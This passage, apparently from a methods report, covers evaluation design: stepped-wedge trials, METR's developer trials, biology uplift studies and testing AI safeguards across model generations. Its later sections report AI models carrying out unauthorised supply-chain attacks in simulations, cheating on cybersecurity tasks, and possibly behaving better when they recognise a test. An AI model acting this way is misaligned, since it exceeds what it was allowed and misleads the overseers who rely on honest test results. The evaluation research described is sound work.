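The last weight is negative. If the intervention reduces risk by 2 points in a group's first period of use, 6 in its second and 10 in its third, the average reduction is 6 points but the estimate is zero. With reductions of 0, 5 and 10 points, the estimate is a 2.5-point *increase* in risk.

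This happens because the model has only one intervention effect. When group 1's risk keeps falling after the switch, the further fall becomes part of the estimated general trend. Groups 2 and 3 then appear to have improved no more than they would have without the intervention.

Analysts can avoid the error by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure, but this reduces precision. In this small design, the average of the three effects has about 2.5 times the variance of the single estimate, so the trial would need about 2.5 times as many people to match its precision. Only group 1 provides direct evidence on the longest exposure, and by then no untreated groups remain for comparison. Investigators who expect a learning period should use more groups and more periods, and choose the model before they see the results.

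Estimating a separate effect for each time period doesn't help if the trend differs between groups. A hospital waiting its turn may start similar practices early, or have fewer staff available because some are preparing for the switch. A simpler design gives the intervention to a random half of the groups at once and makes the other half wait until the study ends. This design usually takes less time and compares equal numbers of groups throughout, so it is the better choice when staff can start that many groups together.

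### Randomising a phased software release

Software developers often release a new version to a small share of users first and then expand it. If the developer randomizes when each user gets the new version, the release can also serve as a trial. For instance, a developer introducing a filter against harmful requests could compare accounts that have the filter with accounts that don't have it yet, using data from the same week.

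The developer has to choose accounts at random. Starting with employees, volunteers or low-risk customers may be a sensible way to catch faults, but it makes the first users different from the rest. Outcomes must be measurable in the same way for everyone and appear quickly compared with the length of each phase. The waiting accounts must stay on a fixed old version. Interference is also a problem, because someone the filter blocks may open another account that doesn't have it yet. Randomising whole organisations or regions can reduce this. The release then becomes a stepped-wedge trial, with the same need for enough groups.

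Even with random assignment, pooling the phases can mislead as badly as it can in response-adaptive randomisation. Suppose 10% of 100,000 accounts have a filter that has no effect in week 1, and 90% have it in week 2. For unrelated reasons, the rate of harmful use falls from 30 to 20 per 10,000 accounts. Pooled over both weeks, the rate is 21 per 10,000 with the filter and 29 without, an apparent reduction of 28%, whereas comparing accounts within each week correctly shows no difference.

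Once everyone has the release, no comparison group remains. If longer-term effects matter, the developer could withhold the new version from a small random group for a while, provided the delay doesn't expose people to a serious known risk. Teams that check results daily also need group-sequential thresholds, or they'll eventually mistake random variation for a success or a failure.

### Simulating drift before launch

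Investigators can test a design before using it by simulating thousands of trials in which they know the true effect. At a minimum, they should try four patterns of drift: none, gradual, sudden, and different by arm. The table shows the average results under each pattern for an intervention with no effect, using the same allocation as before (100 to 100 in period 1 and 150 to 50 in period 2).

| Drift | Control risk, by period | Intervention risk, by period | Pooled result | Result within periods |
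|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | No effect | No effect |
| Gradual fall from 30% to 20% | 27.5%, 22.5% | 27.5%, 22.5% | 1.3-point benefit | No effect |
| Sudden fall between periods | 30%, 20% | 30%, 20% | 2.7-point benefit | No effect |
| New care reaches only the controls | 30%, 20% | 30%, 30% | 3.3-point harm | No effect, then 10-point harm |

In the last row, the comparator has changed in only one arm, so no single estimate can be right for both periods. The investigators need to decide in advance how they would detect this change and which comparison they would report.

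Each scenario should also include a version in which the intervention works, since a design that controls false positives may still miss real benefits. The size, direction and timing of the drift matter too. For example, a sudden change just after an interim analysis is a hard test for sample-size re-estimation and early stopping, because both decisions would be based on conditions that no longer hold.

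The FDA's draft of ICH E20 calls for simulation results on false positives, power, bias, the accuracy of confidence intervals, and the expected size and duration of the trial, with a simpler design as a benchmark. It suggests that 100,000 or more runs per scenario may be needed to estimate the false positive rate. With 1,000 runs, an estimate of 2.5% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, too large to distinguish it from 3%. Using 100,000 runs reduces the standard error to about 0.05 points.

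ICH also asks for simulation scenarios that cover the plausible range of treatment effects, event rates, enrolment and dropout. Its examples in the section on simulation do not include time trends, which is surprising because ICH warns about trends in the section on response-adaptive randomisation. A design could pass simulations of every listed example and still fail under a modest trend.

### What ICH E20 says about change, and its current status

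Outside response-adaptive randomisation, ICH treats change over time mainly as a question of whether a trial's stages are consistent with each other. It advises investigators to compare results from before and after an interim analysis, and to check for changes in who enrolled or how staff ran the trial. Unexpected differences may affect how regulators interpret the result. For Bayesian designs that borrow outside data, ICH generally prefers recent data and asks whether the other care participants received was similar enough to that in the trial. ICH describes the draft's Bayesian section as "not fully harmonized".

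ICH's members endorsed the draft E20 guideline on 25 June 2025 and opened it for consultation, with a European deadline of 30 November 2025, according to *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collected the responses for ICH's working group, and EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* includes a request to recognize platform trials explicitly.

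E20 still appeared to be a draft in early October 2026. The ICH Assembly adopted an annex on good clinical practice at its June meeting. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists several other guidelines on which the Assembly heard of progress, but not E20. The Assembly is due to meet next on 17 and 18 November 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*.

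## Why is it hard to keep a control group without AI?

A staggered rollout works because the groups still waiting don't have the intervention yet. Studies of AI's effects rarely have such a group, because most people can already use AI. Researchers have to ask participants to give it up, and some will refuse, cheat or use it without noticing.

This is a particular problem for human uplift studies, in which the control group has to do the same task without the AI system. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, seven examined whether AI could help someone do serious harm, so greater success with AI in those studies means greater risk.

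Safety decisions draw on these studies because other tests usually don't measure how much a model helps people. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, shows what a model can do but not whether a novice would know what to ask it or notice a wrong answer. Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, seldom have a control group. Many AI developers have promised to add protections once a model crosses a capability threshold, and some thresholds refer to how much the model increases what people can do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many thresholds do not specify whether the people in the comparison already use AI.

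### METR's first developer trial

METR's two trials measured productivity, not misuse, but they show in unusual detail how a control condition can break down. They are also indirectly relevant to safety, because AI that speeds up programming could speed up AI research.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then allowed or banned AI for each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Randomizing tasks rather than people meant that every developer worked both with and without AI. The researchers paid developers $150 an hour and collected screen recordings to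 check whether they followed the rules.

They defined the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI banned) − 1

and used the developers' predictions to adjust for differences in difficulty. The result was an increase of 19%. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. Simply asking the developers would therefore have given an answer about 40 percentage points from the measured one.

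Fixing the task list before randomisation prevents AI from inflating the result by splitting work into more pieces or producing longer code, but developers still choose what goes on the list. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls leaving out tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, so some selection was already happening in early 2025.

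### When people refuse the control condition

The follow-up began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. METR (2026) reports separate estimates for the 10 returning developers and the 47 new ones.

| Trial | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI allowed (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | $50 | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
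| Late 2025, new | 47 | $50 | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR doubts both because some developers declined to take part and others held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

The average time AI saves can look much smaller if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, for an average of 30%. If the developer holds back 30 of those 40, the average saving on the remaining 70 tasks is only 17%.

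Now suppose AI improves and saves 80% on those 40 tasks, so the developer holds back all of them. The true average saving rises to 38%, but the trial's estimate will be 10%, and AI will seem to have become less useful. In a misuse study, the same pattern would make a model look safer when it had become more dangerous.

Randomisation still makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit, but tasks abandoned after randomisation are a more damaging problem. Some developers in the follow-up were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest to do by hand, the average time without AI is too low, and the estimate is wrong even for the submitted tasks.

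Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes most of the developers' refusal to work without AI to higher expectations of AI. But it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so it is unclear how many developers would have accepted the control condition at the old rate. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. That is reasonable for the bias from missing people and tasks, but other problems could push the estimate either way. For example, some developers said that the quality of their finished code differed between the two conditions, which a measure of time alone does not capture.

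### What METR could do instead

Of the six alternatives METR lists, shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, address refusal most directly, since a person who won't give up AI for months may do so for a few days. But these experiments are likely to become more expensive. In a later report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) noted that the cost of randomised trials might rise as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

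Giving every developer the same fixed task would stop them from holding tasks back, but it would lose the main strength of the first trial, in which experienced people did real work on code they knew well. Researchers could record how long a fixed task takes without AI now and reuse those times in later years, but the earlier developers would be non-concurrent controls. Programmers who rarely code by hand may also get slower at it, so the control condition itself could change over time.

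METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back a particular task. But METR acknowledges that people who won't do half their work without AI are even less likely to do all of it without AI. The design would also have less statistical power, because the trial would compare 57 people instead of more than 800 tasks.

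The remaining options are observational data, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone. These don't require anyone to go without AI, but they also don't directly show what people would have done without it. METR cites an estimate that Claude Code, an AI coding agent, writes about 4% of the code changes on the hosting site GitHub. This is evidence of how widely people use the agent, but not of how much time it saves them.

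METR has since tried the questionnaire, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Value can rise less than speed if people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project hardly needs.

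The survey avoids the problem of refusal by asking each respondent to imagine working without AI, but the first trial showed that people can do this badly. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. When METR examined seven respondents who had given especially high answers, it could see public results of the work for only two, and it judged both of their claims exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

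As of early October 2026, METR does not appear to have published a newer randomised estimate. Of METR's six options, a short, well-paid experiment with fixed tasks would probably do the most to restore a usable control group. A biology trial in the summer of 2025 had most of these features.

### A control group that mostly stayed without AI

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomised 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group could use the internet. The other group could also use current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

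The researchers worked hard to keep the control group from using AI. Participants worked on laptops supplied by the study, in a laboratory with a separate space for each group. Firewalls blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. Participants could read discussion forums but could not post on them or use email or messaging. They also had to agree not to study the tasks at home.

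These measures seem to have worked. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to using AI occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. If the control participants answered truthfully, they used AI in at most about 1% of their sessions. Excluding these four people did not change the conclusions. The control condition did not drive people away either, as 12 people in the control group and 13 in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions.

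Novices in a laboratory give up less by working without AI than professional programmers do, because they aren't used to doing this work with it. The novices were also paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. The two trials therefore don't show that firewalls alone would have preserved METR's control group.

Four of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 5 of 76 in the control group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase in success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial would need about 317 people per arm to detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power, roughly four times as many as this one had.

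The researchers also fitted a hierarchical model that treated all five tasks as related. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and concluded that effects above 2.62 are unlikely. This estimate is more informative than the main result but less reliable, because they chose the analysis after the trial and had only five tasks from which to estimate how much AI's effect varies between tasks.

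Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, although the differences at individual steps were often small. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059).

The control condition stayed fixed while the intervention changed. The AI group received GPT-5 on 7 August, with about 12 of the 39 sessions left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with about 5 left. Everyone in the group got access at the same time, so the comparison remained fair. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the most capable AI.

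### What "internet only" now means

The two trials excluded different uses of AI from their control conditions. Becker and colleagues banned chatbots and AI-written code suggestions but allowed search engines, which sometimes use AI. Hong and colleagues removed AI from search as well. If AI answers in search results helped the developers in METR's first trial, that trial measured the effect of adding AI tools to a search engine that already used some AI.

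The choice can change the result a great deal. In this invented example, 15% of novices complete a task with a new model:

| Control condition | Success in the control group | Increase with the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web with all AI blocked | 5% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| Web as people normally find it, with AI in search | 8% | 7 points | 1.9 |
| Web plus the best existing public model | 12% | 3 points | 1.25 |

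All three results are correct, but they measure different effects. The first measures what AI adds in total. The second measures what the new model adds for someone who only searches the web, and the third measures what its release adds for someone who already uses the best alternative. If researchers called both of the first two controls "internet only", readers could not tell why the model tripled success in one study and less than doubled it in another.

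The second control also changes, even when the study design stays the same. If search companies improve their AI answers so that 12% of people succeed with an ordinary search, the ratio will fall from 1.9 to 1.25, although the new model is as capable as before. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that gradual shifts like this create a "boiling frog" problem, because they can hide a large rise in what people can do.

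Blocking AI gives a more stable control, but researchers have to keep updating the block as companies add AI to ordinary websites. Blocking also can't filter out every article written with AI, or undo what participants learned from a chatbot before they enrolled. The filtered group also becomes less realistic over time, since few people planning something harmful would switch off the AI in their search engine. A trial could include both a filtered and an unfiltered control group, but it would need about 50% more participants. Where that is too expensive, researchers should at least list what they blocked and record what an ordinary search offered at the time.

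### What practitioners have run into

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed the 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. Only one of those who agreed worked at an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems specific to companies' internal studies. The table lists four of the difficulties, the proposed remedies, and an assessment of what each remedy leaves unsolved.

| Difficulty | What practitioners described | Proposed remedies | What remains |
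|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a control | Some studies allow only basic search, while others offer human experts or other software | Name the technology that AI is replacing, and agree on standard controls for common settings | Standard controls go out of date |
| Contamination and spillover | Controls can get AI far more easily than patients can get a trial drug, and classmates or colleagues share what they learn | Restricted laptops, separate groups, monitoring, and an amnesty for people who admit breaking the rules | Strict control makes the setting less realistic |
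| Changing user skill | A novice may gain little from AI now but much more after six months of practice | Measure experience, balance it between groups, train participants or adjust for it | Future users may be more skilled than anyone in the study |
| Silent model updates | A model can change while its name stays the same | Guaranteed access to a fixed snapshot, with clear version numbers | Researchers depend on the provider, and a snapshot ages |

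Paskov and colleagues think only the last of these problems is specific to language models. The other three also occur in trials in other fields, but the usual remedies work less well with AI. Patients who want an experimental drug usually can't buy it, whereas a control participant in an AI study may have several chatbots on their phone.

A study of misuse should motivate participants to succeed, because a real attacker would be motivated. But a large prize for success also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. An amnesty after the study removes one reason to lie about cheating, provided participants believe they will still be paid if they admit it.

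User skill affects even a perfectly controlled comparison. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of AI training before randomisation, which made the groups more alike at the start. Yet people who used AI more during the trial were not clearly more successful at the one task where the researchers checked for this link. Four hours may have been too little training, or people who used AI often may not have used it well.

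Participants also know which group they are in. Those without AI may get discouraged and try less, which would make AI look more helpful than it is, or try harder to show they can do without it, which would make it look less helpful. In the biology trial, control participants became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so there is little sign that the difference in beliefs distorted the result.

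### What the 33 guidelines ask for

Paskov and colleagues collected problems and possible remedies, while *Principles and Guidelines* gives researchers 33 guidelines covering the whole course of a trial, from stating a theory of how AI might help to sharing the data afterwards. Under these guidelines, researchers should specify and justify the control condition, which might be no tool, standard practice, another tool or a copy of the AI interface with its AI features switched off. They should measure participants' experience with AI before randomisation and balance it between the groups. They should also track what participants use through activity logs or screen recordings, instead of relying on an exit survey.

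The two papers differ most clearly on cheating. Some of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested excluding data from participants who broke the rules. *Principles and Guidelines* makes intention-to-treat the main analysis, comparing participants by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. This is the better default because control participants who turn to AI may be the ones who were struggling, and removing them would leave a stronger control group than random assignment produced.

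Intention-to-treat has its own cost, because cheating then shrinks the measured effect. As a secondary analysis, the guidelines recommend estimating the effect among compliers, the people who use AI if and only if they are assigned to it:

effect among compliers = difference between the assigned groups / (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Suppose 90% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use AI, and the success rate is 6 percentage points higher in the AI group. The effect among compliers, the people who use AI if assigned to it and not otherwise, is 6 / (0.9 − 0.3), or 10 points. This formula assumes that assignment affects success only through the use of AI, and that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. It doesn't restore lost precision, because detecting a 6-point difference takes nearly three times as many people as detecting a 10-point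 difference.

Such a correction would not fix METR's second trial, because the missing tasks never entered it. The guidelines call for tracking how many of the people screened go on to enrol, which would reveal some refusals but not the tasks that developers leave off their lists. To at least count and describe those tasks, researchers would need to ask developers for a complete list of upcoming work before letting them exclude any.

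The guidelines' statistical requirements are hard to meet. They suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which requires about 170 to 300 people per arm for 80% power at the 0.5% significance threshold. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total. Even if its planning assumptions had been right, the biology trial would have had only about 58% power at a two-sided 0.5% level.

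A strict threshold makes sense for claims that AI improves productivity, where a false positive might lead companies to waste money. In a misuse study, missing a real increase in risk may be the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes that mistake more likely. Researchers could choose the threshold based on how much harm each error would do, and report the largest increase in risk consistent with the data. Nobody has yet checked whether studies that follow the guidelines are more reliable.

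### Whether to test hypotheses at all

Some researchers doubt that this kind of trial is worth pursuing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory biology. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed a routine three-day procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

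Chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They recommend that researchers instead watch closely, divide the procedure into segments, and record each mistake and how the person reacted to it. In early sessions, for example, an AI system told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Observations like this can show where AI helps or fails, and where a safeguard might work.

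Randomisation with enough participants can deal with variation between people, so the stronger objection to trials is practical. A large trial takes months, costs a lot and can't be repeated for every new model. The biology trial also supports part of the case for description, since recording 22 steps showed progress that the main outcome missed.

Without a comparison group, though, an observer who sees a novice follow the AI's advice and succeed can't tell whether the same person would have managed with a video. Participants in both arms of the biology trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that regulators and designers do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. That is hard to reconcile with the thresholds AI companies have adopted, which can determine whether a model needs more protection before release.

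Choosing a task is difficult under either approach. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that any benefit from AI is easy to see. In the biology trial, few people with or without AI completed the core tasks, which left the researchers with nine successes to analyse. A study can avoid relying on a single success rate by using a task with several measurable stages, some of which most novices can reach.

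As a compromise, Romero-Severson and colleagues propose that researchers run one or more large studies with people, identify exactly where AI makes a difference, and turn those moments into a benchmark for every later model. This would cost far less than repeated trials and would need no new control group each time. But the benchmark would be based on where novices got stuck in one particular year. They may get stuck elsewhere as people become more skilled with AI and interfaces change, so researchers would still have to repeat the human study occasionally.

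## How can an AI safeguard be tested when the model beneath it keeps being replaced?

Human uplift studies need people who will work without AI, but many tests of safeguards need no participants. Researchers send a model the same requests with and without the safeguard and count the harmful responses. However, developers often replace the model within months, and its successor may be more or less dangerous without a safeguard than the old model was.

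AI testing has a large advantage over medicine because evaluators who have a saved snapshot of an old model can run the same test on it and a new model in the same week. Researchers can't treat the patients from the Detroit sepsis trial again to compare their results with those of modern care.

### Old and new models side by side

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made such a comparison in late 2026 when it ran three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Because it attempted the same network, AISI could rule out an easier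 test as the reason the newer models succeeded.

A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. If it affected all three equally, the comparison between them is still fair, although the test was easier than planned. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results describe the control condition of a safeguard test and don't measure how well the safeguards work.

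Success rates also stop being useful when every run succeeds. Both Astra models scored 100%, but the median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Only measures such as cost would reveal the effect of a safeguard that made attacks slower and more expensive without preventing them.

A useful snapshot has to include the model and any filter or hidden instructions used with it, because researchers can't rebuild the old control condition without them. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) defines a version as everything that can change the system's decision, including its prompts, tools, workflow, code and sampling settings.

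### What can spoil the comparison

Developers can withdraw old models, which makes a rerun impossible for anyone outside the company. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because researchers can keep their own copies. Researchers can also run the same copy in every round of testing to help compare results across rounds. If the unchanged model's harmful-response rate rises from 10% to 14%, the test has probably become harsher. Researchers can use that rise to adjust a withdrawn model's old result, but, as with period adjustment in platform trials, they must assume that the test change would have affected both models equally.

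Many evaluations use another AI model to grade the responses, and that grader can change too. A new grader may count more or fewer responses as harmful. Regrading the old model's saved responses with the new grader solves this problem, even if the old model is no longer available. Saved responses don't help when the test software changes, because the old model might have responded differently under the new software.

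Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with one piece of test software and 90% with another that helps it keep track of long tasks. If an evaluator published the first score in one year and the second the next, the same model would appear to have improved by 30 percentage points.

AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the best models appear to improve. A fixed limit gives every model the same conditions, but it may hold back a new model that can make better use of extra computing. Testing each model at several limits shows whether the ranking depends on the limit.

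Researchers can separate a change in the model from a change in the test by running the old model on the new test. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, proposed this for medical AI devices whose models and test data are updated together. Burgon and colleagues work at the FDA. The calculation comes down to

total change = (new model on new test − old model on new test) + (old model on new test − old model on old test)

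The first bracket is the effect of the new model, and the second is the effect of the new test. Suppose an old model gave harmful responses to 6% of requests under the old grader, and its successor also scores 6% under a new one. If the old model scores 12% under the new grader, the new model has halved the rate of harmful responses, but the score is unchanged because switching graders doubled the measured rate.

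In one of Burgon and colleagues' simulations, a model that classified chest X-rays scored highest at the update where the new test data were least challenging for it. They also recommend testing each new model on older test sets, which matters for safeguards because attackers can go back to old methods.

Rerunning the test on each new model doesn't correct for models that recognise tests. A model might respond harmfully to 6% of requests in ordinary use, and its successor might do the same but recognise half of all tests and behave well in those. The successor's measured rate would be 3%, so it would look twice as safe. If a safeguard halved the rate in both tests and ordinary use, the test would correctly show a halving, but the measured reduction would be 1.5 percentage points instead of 3. The safeguard could also make the model better at recognising tests, and then the measured ratio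 would be wrong too.

### One safeguard on three generations

The safest design tests each model with and without the safeguard. In one invented example, a developer's newer models are less harmful even without the safeguard, and adding it halves the risk from each of them.

| Model | Harmful responses without the safeguard | Harmful responses with it | Reduction | Prompts needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
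| Oldest | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 196 |
| Middle | 6% | 3% | 3 points | 745 |
| Newest | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5 points | 1,530 |

The change of model cut the unprotected rate almost sevenfold, from 20% to 3%, and the safeguard halved the newest model's rate, from 3% to 1.5%. Someone who compared the newest protected model with the oldest unprotected one would see a 13-fold reduction, most of which came from the change of model.

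The misleading comparison is easy to make because it needs only two numbers, which the developer may already have published. It leaves out the newest model's rate without the safeguard. Testers can easily switch off a filter to measure that rate, but safety training is part of the model itself. For safety training, the right comparator is a copy of the same model from just before that training. Any further training might change how often a model refuses requests, so a stricter comparator would be a copy given the same amount of training on unrelated material.

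The last column uses the sample-size formula given earlier, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. A safeguard gets harder to evaluate as the model beneath it gets safer. Testing it on the newest model takes almost eight times as many prompts as on the oldest, although the relative effect is the same.

Researchers need fewer prompts if they send the same ones with and without the safeguard and analyze only those where the outcome differs. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), comparisons between independent samples are uncommon in AI evaluation. If the safeguard prevents half of the newest model's harmful responses and never causes a new one, about 520 prompts are enough. If it prevents harm on 2% of prompts but causes it on another 0.5%, the test needs about 870 prompts to detect the same net effect.

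All these numbers hold only if the prompts are independent. Test sets often contain many rewordings of the same request, which tend to succeed or fail together. With ten versions of each request and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, 1,530 prompts provide about as much information as 410 independent ones.

### Why thousands of prompts on three models are still three models

Analysts can combine the six groups of results in one hierarchical model:

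log-odds of a harmful response = overall level + prompt effect + model effect + S × (average safeguard effect + safeguard-by-model effect)

S is 1 when the safeguard is on and 0 when it is off. The prompt effect accounts for some requests provoking harmful responses more often than others, and the model effect accounts for each model's baseline risk. The safeguard-by-model effect is how much better or worse the safeguard works on a given model than on average. Analysts usually treat the safeguard-by-model effects as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ.

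AISI built a framework called HiBayES for data with this kind of layered structure. The layers matter because repeated measurements aren't independent evidence. *LearnLM* (2024) evaluated a version of Google's Gemini for education. The same people tried each system several times, so the paper used hierarchical regressions to avoid overstating how certain its results were.

Testing with more prompts gives a more precise estimate of how well the safeguard works on each model tested. But extra prompts reveal little about how much its effect varies between models, which determines whether it will work on the next one. Suppose researchers have used enough prompts to know the safeguard's effect on three models exactly. It multiplies the harmful-response rate by 0.4 on the first, 0.5 on the second and 0.625 on the third.

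On average, the safeguard halves harm. If a fourth model is another random draw from the same distribution, the 95% prediction interval for its ratio runs from about 0.17 to 1.52. The safeguard could therefore cut harm on the next model by 83% or increase it by 52%, and testing more prompts on the first three models would not narrow that range. With ten models and the same spread, the interval would run from 0.29 to 0.85, and the researchers could be fairly confident of some benefit.

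The model also does not use the order of the generations. The three ratios rise by 25% each time, so the safeguard may be getting steadily weaker. If that continues, the next ratio will be 0.78, not 0.5. But three random numbers will be in increasing order one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

A narrow prior for τ would narrow the interval, but the added certainty would come from the analysts' assumption rather than the data. It is better to test models of different sizes and from different developers, though models from one company often share training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independently developed models would. Even with a good estimate for the next model, evaluators still need to test it, though they can use the estimate to decide how soon.

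### When the newer model is riskier

The risk from a model without safeguards can rise from one generation to the next. In September 2026, AISI published simulations of a cybersecurity exercise in which models could attack software outside the scope of their instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this activity.

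A rising baseline reverses the error in the three-generation example. Suppose a safeguard halved Astra's attack rate from 29.2% to 14.6%. Compared with unprotected Sol's 6.3%, it would seem to have more than doubled attacks. But the higher baseline would make the safeguard easier to test, because detecting a halving from 29.2% takes about 122 independent runs per condition, compared with about 710 from 6.3%.

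The size of the increase is less certain than the figures suggest. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may behave differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Models can also receive different treatment even when the test software stays fixed. In this test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The older models never asked, so they never saw that reply.

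Other measurements don't show the same rise. OpenAI says that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. AISI has measured how often models cheat on cybersecurity tasks, for example by taking a route the rules prohibit. The Decoder gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no clear trend, because the first figure comes from 475 runs and has a 95% interval of about 11% to 17%.

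These results can all be correct, because a model may break rules less often on average and still be more likely to carry out one serious kind of attack. OpenAI has an interest in the favourable result, and AISI tested a narrower set of situations. A safeguard test therefore needs a baseline for the particular behaviour the safeguard is meant to prevent, which a general safety score from the developer can't provide.

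Cheating can also distort a capability test. AISI points out that a model may seem to have solved a hard task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. If a new safeguard stops the cheating, the protected model's score will fall even if its abilities are unchanged.

### Comparators when AI agents develop the safeguards

AI agents have begun to design safety training, and they can produce new methods faster than people can check them, which makes the choice of comparator more pressing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used several comparators, each suited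 to a different question.

| Comparator | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the new training | The leading method did better on a benchmark the agents had not seen, for all ten problems | The agents worked on small models |
| One-attempt ideas from 28 experienced researchers | The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems compared | People could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods |
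| Agents told to start from a human idea | No better than agents that chose their own direction | Both groups of agents had read the same research |

The first comparison comes closest to the design recommended here, because the two copies of the model differ only in the new training. The researchers also tried the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held up. This is useful evidence that the methods work on more than one model, but a larger model from the same period is not a next-generation model.

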